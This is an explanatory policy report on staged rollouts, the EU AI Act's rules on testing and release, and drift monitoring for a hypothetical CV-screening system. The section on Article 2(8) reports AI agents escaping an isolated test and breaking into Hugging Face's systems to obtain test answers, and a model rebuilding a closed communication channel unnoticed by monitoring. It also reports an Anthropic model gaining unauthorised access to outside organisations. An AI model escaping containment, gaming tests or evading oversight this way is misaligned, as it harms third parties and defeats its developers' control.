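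A rule that watched only for crashes would have let the rollout continue. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in the November recall, and 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Total mileage is also a poor basis for widening the rollout, because most miles include no closed lane. After a repair, a better measure is the number of closures the cars have handled correctly. Thirty in a row without a mistake would still be consistent with a failure rate of one in ten, and possibly higher, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure.

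Staging made it easier for Waymo to scale back. The company stopped freeway trips and kept driving on city streets. It could also pause service in a single city, as it did in Atlanta in May 2026 when cars ran into floodwater, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The weak point was Waymo's decision to expand again after repairs that proved insufficient.

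### Updates that reach every machine at once

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file of new detection rules to Windows computers around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rules used 21 input fields but the company's software supplied only 20, so the software tried to read memory that it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million computers had crashed.

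A staged rollout catches this kind of failure most easily. The failure was almost certain on an affected computer and impossible to miss, so p and d were both close to 1, and a first stage of a hundred machines would have revealed it within minutes. CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of its software, but it treated these files as data and sent them to everyone. CrowdStrike's *PIR Executive Summary* (2024) committed the company to starting with a small group, widening in stages and monitoring the computers' performance along the way.

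Withdrawing the file didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Many could not start properly to download the corrected version, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike needed until 29 July to get about 99% of its Windows installations back online. An automatic return to the old version works only if the machine can still carry it out after the fault.

Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had a similar outage on 18 November 2025. It uses a machine learning model to estimate whether a website visitor is a bot. The model relies on a file of traits to consider, and Cloudflare sent a new copy across its network every few minutes. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates and pushed it over a limit of 200 traits, which made the traffic software fail. The first errors reached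 customers at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected them at 11:31, but engineers didn't stop the bad files until 14:24.

The diagnosis took so long partly because Cloudflare was rolling out the database change gradually. Every five minutes the system produced a good or bad file, depending on which part of the database ran the query, and sent it to the whole network. The network kept recovering and failing again, which at first led the engineers to suspect an attack. Staging one component gives little protection if its output goes to everyone, and here it also left the engineers without a comparison group. If half the machines had kept the old file, the engineers would have seen at once which half was failing.

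On an older version of Cloudflare's software, requests went through without errors, but the model's score was zero for all traffic. Customers who had set their sites to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. A monitor that counts errors can miss wrong scores like these, so the CV company should also set an alarm for sudden changes in the distribution of its AI system's scores.

Both companies had a reason to send these files quickly, since the files help stop attackers who keep changing their methods. But a stage can last just a few minutes, and neither file was too urgent to go to 1% of machines first. The crashes would have appeared almost immediately. Cloudflare's first list of remedies included stricter checks on such files and more emergency switches, but not staged rollout of the files. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare sent another change to its whole network at once, causing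 a second, shorter outage.

### Staged access to AI models

Staging the release of a language model is harder if the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2's weights in 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text, so in February it published only a small version. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse, and in November the company said it had seen no strong evidence of any.

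That was limited evidence, because readers rarely know which program wrote a text, so d was small, and anyone planning serious misuse had a reason to wait for the full model. OpenAI also couldn't recall a version once it was released, because people who had downloaded the weights could keep and copy them. Nor did it fully control the pace, since two recent computer science graduates published their own reconstruction of the full-size model in August. The delay still gave researchers some months to study smaller versions, which may be the most that staging can achieve for published weights.

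A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can close an account or withdraw the model. Anthropic used this control to give different groups different access when it released one underlying model as two products in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Restricting access mainly keeps dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. It reveals less about how attackers would behave, because Anthropic tries to keep them out. The protection also depends on Fable's safeguards, because anyone who gets around them is using the same model as the vetted organisations.

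OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages based on where a model is used. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated computing environments. When staff use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse. OpenAI requires a review before staff use a model and another before release.

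Staff use may not be a low-risk first stage for the most capable models. A faulty CV system used by ten employees can do little damage, but an AI agent working inside a laboratory may have access to valuable code and large amounts of computing power. Harm can also begin before this stage. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after an unreleased research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

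Stopping quickly limits the harm done after someone notices a problem, but it doesn't help anyone notice sooner. If a single failure could be catastrophic, a company can't accept the 3/d failures it should expect before it is likely to notice one. In that case, OpenAI's reviewers have to rely on the tests and the strength of the containment.

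## Where testing ends and release begins under the AI Act

A staged rollout can spread a release over months, but the AI Act ties most of a provider's duties to when the system is first placed on the market or put into service. Before then, the provider is testing, and few of the Act's requirements apply. Afterwards, all the requirements for that kind of system apply, regardless of how many people use it.

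Under the Act, an AI system is released when it is either placed on the market or put into service. Placing on the market means making an AI system or general-purpose model available on the EU market for the first time, even for free, as part of a commercial activity. Putting into service means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or for the provider's own use in the EU. For a general-purpose model, only placing on the market counts as release, which causes difficulties when a laboratory uses a model internally.

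Neither definition mentions a number of users, so starting small doesn't reduce the CV company's legal obligations. If it starts with one employer in January 2028, it must finish its tests, documentation and conformity assessment before that employer uses the system for a vacancy. It can't use its first paying customer to find out whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Expanding from one employer to 500 doesn't require another assessment.

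### Whether the Act requires staging

Articles 8 to 27 set out the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of the companies involved, and none of them requires a staged rollout. The closest is Article 9, which requires a provider to take mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, against risks it can't eliminate. Staging could be one of those measures. An authority might argue that a provider who released a risky system to everyone at once had neglected an obvious precaution, but that argument would be hard to win because the Act leaves the choice of measures to the provider.

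The Code of Practice mentions staging in its chapter on general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Commitment 5, signatories implement "appropriate" safety mitigations. The text on the Future of Life Institute's page gives eight examples, and the fourth is staged access. A signatory could open the model only to vetted users at first, widen access on the basis of post-market monitoring, or hold back the model's weights for a time.

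This passage has little legal force, because the Code is voluntary and staging is only an example. A signatory that gives everyone access on the first day complies with Commitment 5 if its other safeguards are appropriate. Two other measures give staging somewhat more weight. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that finds the risks unacceptable must not proceed until it has made them acceptable, if necessary by restricting access to the model, so a limited release may sometimes be the only kind the Code allows. Under Measure 1.2, signatories may also tie the trigger points for their lighter evaluations to user access, so a laboratory could commit to a new evaluation each time it gives more people access.

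A general duty to release high-risk systems in stages would be a mistake, because some systems have only one customer and a small first stage does little to reveal rare failures. It would be better to require providers to record how they plan to widen access and what would make them stop, or why they see no need for stages. Most companies that stage releases already write this down, and an inspector could compare the plan with what the company did.

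### Trials with real people under Article 60

A provider who wants evidence from real use before release can run what the Act calls "testing in real-world conditions". Under Article 3(57), such a test doesn't count as placing on the market or putting into service if the provider meets every condition in Article 57 or 60. If the CV company forgets to ask applicants for consent, it loses this protection, and an authority could treat the trial as an unlawful release.

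Suppose the company wants to try its system at a Dutch employer that receives 1,000 applications a day. Under *Article 60*, it has to do the following:

1. Write a testing plan that covers the aims, method, place, participants, duration and monitoring, and submit it to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale.
2. Wait for approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law doesn't allow approval by silence.
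3. Register the test in the EU database under an EU-wide identification number. A company based outside the EU also needs a legal representative there.
4. Tell the employer everything relevant to its decision to take part, and sign an agreement on who is responsible for what.
5. Get informed consent from the people who take part in the test.
6. Have qualified people at both companies oversee the test, with extra protection for participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability.
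7. Make sure that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's rankings.
8. Stop once the test has achieved its aims, and after six months at the latest. The company can add up to six months if it first notifies the authority and explains why.
9. Tell the authority the final outcome.

If a serious incident happens during the test, the company must report it and immediately reduce the danger. If it can't reduce the danger, it must suspend or end the test. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system. Authorities can inspect the test unannounced, and the company is liable for any damage under ordinary liability law.

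To obtain consent under Article 61, the company must tell participants before the test about its purpose, duration and possible inconvenience, and how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded. Participants can refuse, or withdraw later without giving a reason, and the company may not disadvantage them for either. It must date and document the consent and give them a copy. The European Commission's *Recital 141* page adds that this consent is separate from any consent under data protection law, so the company may have to ask applicants for two different permissions.

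Job applicants may not feel free to refuse, because those who need the job may suspect that refusal will count against them despite assurances in the consent form. The employer would have to offer an equally good alternative, such as a recruiter who reads the application without the system. Applicants who agree may also differ from those who refuse, for example by being more confident about their CVs, which would make the results less representative.

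Reversal is also a problem, because an employer can't undo a rejection once it has given the job to somebody else. The safest solution is for a recruiter to read every application in the trial before the employer decides. This is expensive, but it makes the trial much more informative. By the calculation in the previous section, at 1,000 applications a day the company would probably need 300 days to notice a one-in-10,000 failure if people notice a tenth of failures, but only 60 days if recruiters read everything and notice half. If half the applicants refuse to take part, these times double to 600 and 120 days, and 600 days is longer than Article 60 allows. A trial under Article 60 can therefore reveal rarer failures than an ordinary first stage of the same size, provided that recruiters read every application.

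Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement where asking people might make the test impossible. These tests must not have any negative effect on the people involved, and the provider must delete their data afterwards.

Few companies have a reason to use Article 60 for an Annex III system yet. Until 2 December 2027, the CV company can sell its system without meeting the high-risk requirements, so it gains little from testing under Article 60, which has stricter rules than selling does. After that date, Article 60 and the sandboxes will be the main legal ways to test an unfinished system on real applicants.

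### The Omnibus extensions and regulatory sandboxes

Article 60 originally covered only the uses listed in Annex III. The Omnibus extended it to products under Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices and lifts. The existing laws on testing those products still apply, so a maker of diagnostic software can't use Article 60 to avoid the rules on clinical trials of devices.

The Omnibus also added *Article 60a* for products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and trains. A member state that chooses to permit tests must adopt its own framework, alone or with others, and notify the Commission before using it. The company and the authority have to agree on a testing plan, so the authority's silence doesn't count as approval. Most of Article 60's other conditions carry over, including those on time limits, consent and liability.

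The condition that people can reverse the system's decisions does not carry over, presumably because a car can't undo a turn it has made. The consent condition is harder to interpret. The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates" in the test. A passenger clearly participates, but it's less clear whether a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car does. If pedestrians had to consent, nobody could test a car on a public road, so lawmakers probably didn't mean to include them. A national framework could usefully clarify this. The Commission briefed member states on such frameworks for autonomous vehicles on 18 November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

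Regulatory sandboxes, under Article 57, are a more closely supervised alternative. A company develops and tests its system for a limited time before release, sometimes with real people, under a plan agreed with a public authority. The authority gives guidance and, at the end, a report that the company can use in its conformity assessment. The company remains liable for damage, but authorities can't fine it under the Act if it follows the plan and their guidance in good faith. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #102* (2026) reports that the May 2026 deal on the Omnibus widened access to sandboxes, including one at EU level. A small company that isn't sure what "appropriate" accuracy means would probably learn more in a sandbox, if it can get a place, than by testing under Article 60.

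### When an update counts as a new release

Most staged releases are updates to products already on sale. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only existing customers will use the new version. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose.

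Some changes to the CV system are easy to classify. If the company adds Portuguese to a product it had assessed for Dutch and German, it changes the intended purpose. Moving to faster servers changes neither the purpose nor the scores. But if the company replaces the language model it rents from an AI lab, the classification depends on what it means for compliance to be "affected". On a narrow reading, compliance is affected only if the system may no longer meet the requirements. On a broad reading, it is affected by any change that could alter accuracy or robustness, which would include nearly every retraining.

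Recital 128 supports a fairly broad reading. It refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. If a new operating system can count as such a change, a new language model surely can too. But recitals aren't binding, and a company that updates every week has an interest in the narrow reading.

Providers can rely on the exception for planned changes, which covers retraining by engineers as well as systems that learn by themselves. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be, but accepting one as vague as "We will improve the ranking model from time to time" would make the rule meaningless.

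The company must make this classification before it stages an update. If the update is a substantial modification, the company must finish the new assessment before sending it to even 1% of customers. Otherwise, the company may stage the update or send it to everyone at once. Because the company may not know before the first stage whether an update affects compliance, it should run its usual tests on every update, including those it expects to be harmless.

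For general-purpose models, the Code has a similar rule in Measure 7.6. If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously weakens its original argument for the model's safety, it has to complete a new full risk assessment and update its Model Report before it makes the change available. A customer that modifies somebody else's model has much more freedom, because under the European Commission's guidelines it becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The CV company would use far less than that to train a licensed model on job applications, but it remains the provider of the screening system.

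### Four borderline cases

Under the AI Act, first releasing a system to 1% of customers counts as a full release, because releasing it to even one customer would. An update to a product already on sale counts as a new release only if it is a substantial modification.

A free closed trial is usually a release as well. If the company invites five employers to use a "beta" version for real vacancies, it puts the system into service, because it is supplying the system to deployers for its intended purpose. The beta label and the lack of a charge don't change this. The company can avoid this by running the trial under Article 60 or in a sandbox, or by giving the employers only invented job applications.

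The same probably holds for general-purpose models. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include giving access through a programming interface (an API) and copying the model onto a customer's own infrastructure. None of them depends on how many customers have access. The Code's wording also suggests that giving access to a small group of vetted users counts, because it describes widening access on the basis of post-market monitoring, which implies that the model is already on the market.

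Shadow running at one employer, where no recruiter sees the scores, is the least clear of the four. If the employer sends copies of its applications to the company, which processes them on its own servers, this looks like ordinary testing before release. If the company installs the system at the employer and connects it to incoming applications, it has supplied the software to a business and is testing outside the laboratory, but nobody is using the system for its intended purpose of ranking applicants for a recruiter.

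The definition of real-world testing depends on where and why the provider tests, and it doesn't exempt harmless tests. This weakens the best argument against requiring consent here, which is that Article 60's safeguards exist because of the possible consequences for individuals, and hidden scores have almost none. A cautious company would copy the applications to its own servers, if data protection law allows it, and use Article 60 for anything installed at the employer.

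Whether a provider's use of its own system counts as testing or release depends on what its staff use it for. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a provider's own use in the EU. The CV company is still testing if employees try the system on made-up vacancies, but it has put the system into service if it ranks real applicants for its own programming jobs. Those applicants get the same protection as applicants to any other company that uses the system.

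The Act is much less clear about general-purpose models, because it doesn't provide for a model to be "put into service". Under the Commission's guidelines, internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market if the process is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights in the EU. The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

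Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, concludes that the Act could cover internal use in several ways, most simply when a company builds a model into a system that its staff in the EU then use. On this view, the exception in Article 2(6) for models built and used only for scientific research would be narrow. It wouldn't cover a model that helps to develop the next commercial model, because that use serves product development. Pistillo concedes that the line between science and product development is blurred and calls the whole question open.

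Most leading laboratories are in the United States, and it is also unclear whether internal use by staff in San Francisco counts as use "in the Union". OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. If that kind of use falls outside the Act, a laboratory can run its most capable model for half a year before most of the Act's duties apply to it.

### Article 2(8) and the Hugging Face incident

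Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until the system or model reaches the market or goes into service. Without this exemption, a developer might have to comply with the Act before every experiment. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers seem to have assumed that developers choose whether a test takes place in the laboratory or in the real world, an assumption that proved wrong in July 2026.

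On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents involved were its own. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills in an isolated environment without internet access, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped and entered Hugging Face's live systems to get the test answers. As far as anyone knows, nobody had told them to.

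In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters adds details from a talk two OpenAI employees gave in August. Several copies of the model had shared their results with one another. When OpenAI closed the channel they were using, a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. OpenAI's monitoring failed to raise an alert, and staff found out through an unrelated outage about two months later.

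Küsters argues that the incident, in which an AI system attacked another company, probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. The model was unreleased and the test was internal, so Article 2(8) applied. The duty to report serious incidents, in Article 55(1)(c), falls on providers of models that are on the market. On this reading, the AI Office had no clear right to a report.

The opposing view starts from the fact that the Act's exemption for testing doesn't cover real-world testing. Risto Uuk, who heads European policy research at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex (2026) that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. This reading makes sense given the exemption's purpose. Laboratory tests are exempt because they don't normally affect anybody outside, and that reason no longer applies once an agent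 is inside another company's computers.

The Act's wording fits this view less well. It defines real-world testing as a provider's temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, done to gather data and check conformity. OpenAI meant to test its models in isolation, and their escape was an accident. Article 60 also covers only high-risk systems, so it offers no procedure for a general-purpose model. A court could still give the words their everyday meaning and hold that a test that reaches live systems takes place in real-world conditions, but it would have to depart from the Act's definition.

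The Commission has suggested another route, telling MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market. It said it would assess each incident individually. Taken literally, this goes too far, because Article 2(8) would exempt almost nothing if testing a model before release could count as placing it on the market. Pistillo's version is more workable. It exempts tests that come before any use, but applies the Act once a company starts using a model internally. Whether the Act applied to the Hugging Face incident would then depend on whether OpenAI's staff were already using the unreleased model for ordinary work, and where.

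A simpler argument may be that one of the models had already been released. Arnold and Llerena name GPT-5.6 Sol alongside "a powerful, unreleased model", which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was public, though not with its safeguards off. Küsters and MLex mention only unreleased models. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market and took part in the attack, OpenAI was the provider of a released model involved in the incident. Küsters's objection would then be much weaker, because running a released model in a test doesn't take it off the market.

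The Code, which OpenAI has signed, also supports reporting. Signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the Code includes development before release, and cyberattacks are among the events to report. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act to activities the Act excludes. It can show what a company promised, which is useful to the AI Office mainly if the Act applies.

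Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. They also note that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office, but a company may report out of caution, so the disclosure doesn't show that the Act required it. Their conclusion fits the difference between the two models. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, the better reading is that OpenAI had to report its part in the attack, provided the harm was serious enough. If only unreleased models had been involved, Küsters's reading would fit the text better, and OpenAI could probably have left the incident unreported without breaking the Act.

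It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. In a separate case known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article acknowledges that the law isn't entirely clear on this threshold, although its headline presents the lack of a report as a failure to follow the rules.

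The AI Office has begun requesting information before the question of scope is settled. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, and by early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Citing the same report, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) says that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

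These requests are useful even if the July test was exempt. Both companies have other models on the EU market, and how they contain their tests is relevant to whether they manage the risks of those models properly. A fine for the July test would be much harder to defend in court, because the Commission would first have to show that the Act covered it.

Lawmakers could have addressed internal use explicitly, as California did in SB 53, its frontier AI law, which requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Yet Arnold and Llerena doubt that even SB 53 required OpenAI to report the incident. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury or very large damage, and the fourth requires that a model deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Covering internal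 use is therefore not enough if the reporting threshold is too high.

Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, through the Code or guidance, how laboratories should report serious incidents in pre-release tests, and notes that aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Act would need an update if the exemption covers models that escape from tests. Guidance would be quicker, but it can't create a duty that Article 2(8) rules out, so the main doubt would remain. A short amendment could keep the exemption for contained tests and require a report whenever a model under test gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems. Laboratories could still test dangerous abilities without seeking permission for each test, and the AI Office could require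 a report without first establishing whether the model was on the market.

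## Post-market monitoring and the duty to carry it out

Once employers use the CV-screening system for real vacancies, three parties have to check on it. The company carries out post-market monitoring across all its customers. Each employer, as a deployer, oversees its own use. A national authority carries out market surveillance, which means checking whether products on sale comply with the law.

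The company, the employers and the authority have different information and powers. The company can see that Portuguese nurses score low across 40 employers, even when no single employer has enough of them to notice a pattern, and only the company can repair the system. Each employer knows whom it interviewed, whom it hired and how the new hires performed. The authority doesn't follow daily use, but it can demand documents and order a product off the market. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, equality bodies that need a provider's documents ask this authority, which must get them from the provider if necessary.

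### What each signal can detect

Input statistics describe the CVs that arrive, such as their language, file type, layout and length. The company has them within minutes, without anyone having to assess the applicant. They would show that two-column CVs had tripled or that a large employer had changed its application form. They can't show whether the system handled these changes correctly, and they miss changes in meaning, such as when a training provider lowers its standards but its certificate looks the same on a CV.

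Output statistics describe what the system produces, such as the spread of scores, the share of files it can't read and the shortlisting rate for each group. They are just as fast, and they would reveal a fault that gave every applicant a score of zero. But if the system swapped the scores of strong and weak applicants, the spread would stay the same. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes this in credit scoring, where one change in the customers raises scores, another lowers them, and an analyst who looks only at the average concludes that nothing has happened.

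Later outcomes, such as how new staff perform, are the closest measure the company can get of what employers care about. They take a year or more to become available, and they exist only for people who got the job.

The company can also have recruiters score a random sample of applications without seeing the system's scores, since people who see those first tend to agree with them. This finds wrong scores directly, including those given to rejected applicants, and takes days. It is expensive, and a sample of 500 will probably miss a failure that affects one application in 10,000.

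Collecting complaints takes few resources and can reveal failures that nobody thought to measure. But complaints arrive unpredictably, and people can complain only about what they can see. Article 26(11) of the AI Act helps a little by requiring employers to tell applicants that they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. A rejected applicant still doesn't learn that the system misread a date. Few complaints may also mean that people have given up complaining.

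The remaining signal matters most for chatbots, whose failures appear in the text of private conversations. In Anthropic's Clio, published in 2024, a language model summarises each conversation without names or other identifying details, a program groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group. Clio drops groups that contain too few users, so analysts see topics and counts instead of individual chats. It helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation clearly broke the rules.

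A tool like this can show new kinds of use within days, but it misses rare failures because a problem that affects three people falls below the minimum group size. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes Clio's developers on this "privacy vs. granularity trade-off" and on the risk that their findings don't carry over to other AI systems. Newer work counts failures as well as topics, as OpenAI did when it ran the grader from its replay study on real conversations. The CV company could group the reasons recruiters type when they overrule a ranking. If 200 of them write something like "ignores part-time work", the company has found a fault that statistics on the scores would not have shown.

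### Why outcomes are often missing

Suppose each vacancy attracts 100 applicants and the employer hires one. The other 99 never do the job, so nobody learns how well they would have done it. The company therefore can't use outcome data to detect the mistake it worries about most, a strong applicant placed in the bottom half. Banks have the same problem with loans. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank takes on 100 customers with an average default risk of 5% and can check after 12 months whether about five defaulted. It can't check whether the people it turned down would have defaulted.

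The outcomes that do exist are also hard to interpret. Nearly everyone hired came from the top 30, so their scores are high and differ little. Even if the system ranks applicants well overall, the scores of the people hired may barely correlate with their later performance, and an employer could wrongly conclude that the system doesn't work. The employer could also wrongly conclude that it does work, if managers who saw the scores judge high scorers more kindly.

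Recruiters' decisions are a poor substitute, even though they are available within days, because recruiters mostly read the applications that the system ranks highly. If the system wrongly ranks a group of applicants low, recruiters rarely see those applications, so the share of rankings they overrule can stay small.

The best remedy is for the recruiter to read two extra applications per vacancy, picked at random from the bottom half. This would take ten minutes per vacancy and, with 1,000 vacancies a day, would cover 2,000 applications. If the system just meets the 1% limit for missed strong applicants, the 50,000 applications in the bottom half each day will include 200 from strong applicants, and recruiters should find about eight of them. A single recruiter will also call some weak applicants strong. If that happens for 1% of the applications read, there will be 20 false finds a day,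 so the panel of three should check each find before the company counts it.

The company could set the alarm to go off at 18 confirmed finds in a day. If nothing has changed, chance alone would cause a false alarm about once in 630 days. If the share of missed applicants doubles to 2%, the alarm goes off after about three days on average. This check measures only whether recruiters would have rated the applicants highly, not how they would have performed, but it covers people the company otherwise knows nothing about.

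### A drift test on the CV-screening system

Where outcomes are late or missing, companies often test for distribution shift, which engineers also call drift. Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI). The company divides applications into categories and compares today's share in each category, pᵢ, with the share in the reference data, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

If the shares are identical, the PSI is zero. Say that two-column CVs rise from 2% to 6% of applications, as in the table.

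| Layout | Reference | Today | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column | 80% | 76% | 0.002 |
| Two columns | 2% | 6% | 0.044 |
| Tables and graphics | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Scanned paper | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.046 |

Many companies set their alert threshold at 0.2 or 0.25, so 0.046 is far too low to trigger an alert. But if the system misreads every two-column CV, it now misreads 4,000 more applications a day, and companies using the usual threshold would miss the problem.

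A test of statistical significance has the opposite fault. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) explains that, without drift, the PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of categories minus one. The numbers of applications in the two data sets are n and m. With 100,000 in each and four layouts, the 5% threshold is 7.81 × 0.00002, or about 0.00016. An increase in two-column CVs from 2% to 2.2% would exceed this threshold, although ordinary variation between days could easily cause such an increase. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically, but that significance tests are also doubtful when samples are very large.

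Small samples cause false alarms with the usual threshold. By the same formula, the PSI for 50 applications in ten categories averages about 0.18 by chance alone. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing had changed. At a threshold of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100 records, on 1.6 days with 200, and on almost none with 300 or more. A CV company that runs the test separately for each small employer would soon ignore the results.

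Singh also concludes that the other methods raised fewer false alarms when each test had a stricter threshold to allow for the many tests a company runs. The detailed results don't support this, since they list the same number of alarms with and without the stricter threshold. The finding about small samples is much clearer.

The company should therefore start from the harm it wants to prevent. If it can't accept more than 1,000 extra two-column CVs a day, it can calculate the PSI for a rise in their share from 2% to 3%, with an equal drop in the share of one-column CVs. The result, 0.004, becomes the alarm threshold.

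### False alarms and delay

A PSI for a single day will miss a small increase that lasts for months. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small differences until they become convincing. Let zₜ be the difference between today's share of two-column CVs and the usual 2%, divided by the usual variation between days, which is 0.2 percentage points in this example. Each day the company updates a running total:

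Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

It raises the alarm when S exceeds a threshold h, and a second total does the same for decreases. The allowance k keeps harmless variation from adding up. In *Statistical Process Control* (2026), Bourazas recommends setting k to half the change the company wants to detect, so k = 0.5 for a change of one standard deviation. If the share settles at 2.2%, z averages 1, so S grows by about 0.5 a day and reaches 5 after about ten days.

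The table gives average times in days. JMP, which makes statistics software, publishes the figures for a CUSUM with h = 5 and for a simpler rule that triggers only when a single day is more than three standard deviations from normal. The figures for h = 4 come from standard statistical tables.

| Share of two-column CVs | Single-day rule | CUSUM, h = 4 | CUSUM, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2% (false alarm) | 370 | 168 | 465 |
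| Rises to 2.05% | 281 | 74 | 139 |
| Rises to 2.1% | 155 | 27 | 38 |
| Rises to 2.2% | 44 | 8 | 10 |

Lowering h from 5 to 4 brings the alarm two days sooner when the share rises to 2.2%, but makes false alarms almost three times as frequent. Smaller increases can also do more damage before the alarm. At h = 5, an increase to 2.2% affects about 2,000 extra applicants before the company notices, and one to 2.05% affects nearly 7,000.

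If the company runs the test on all 120 combinations of language, layout and job family, and each gives one false alarm in 465 days, it will get a false alarm about every four days. To get back to one in 465 days overall, it would have to raise h to about 9.8, which would double the average delay in detecting a change of one standard deviation to 20 days. A company that monitors every combination must therefore either detect changes more slowly or hire more people to investigate alarms. It would do better to run sensitive tests on the few combinations where an error does the most harm.

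After an update, the company can start the total at h/2 instead of zero. According to SigmaXL, another maker of statistics software, this cuts the average delay in detecting a change of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.4 days, while the average time between false alarms falls only to 430 days. All these figures assume that days are independent and vary in a regular way. Applications follow the working week, so the company should compare Mondays with Mondays.

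### Whether a drift alarm means that accuracy has fallen

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, compared drift alarms with accuracy tracking, using a model that looks for 14 conditions and 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from a Canadian hospital group. When COVID-19 arrived, the model's accuracy hardly changed on the measure the sepsis studies used. An alarm that compared both the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones detected the pandemic's arrival and later, with a delay, the end of the first wave.

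The researchers conclude that accuracy is a poor way to detect drift. That is true, but if accuracy really stayed stable, the change the alarm detected was harmless. The accuracy figure may not show whether it did, because COVID-19 wasn't among the 14 conditions and a program had extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, which could themselves have changed. Averaging also hid differences between conditions. When the researchers changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, but the scores for individual conditions moved more.

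The alarms also had weaknesses. The researchers created artificial drift by replacing part of a sample with one type of patient. With 500 images, the alarm never detected extra men, and with 4,000 it did so only once they had replaced 40% of the sample. It detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35 but needed 30% for patients over 65. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. A drift test that works well for school leavers may therefore barely detect an increase in older applicants, so a CV company has to try the test on each group.

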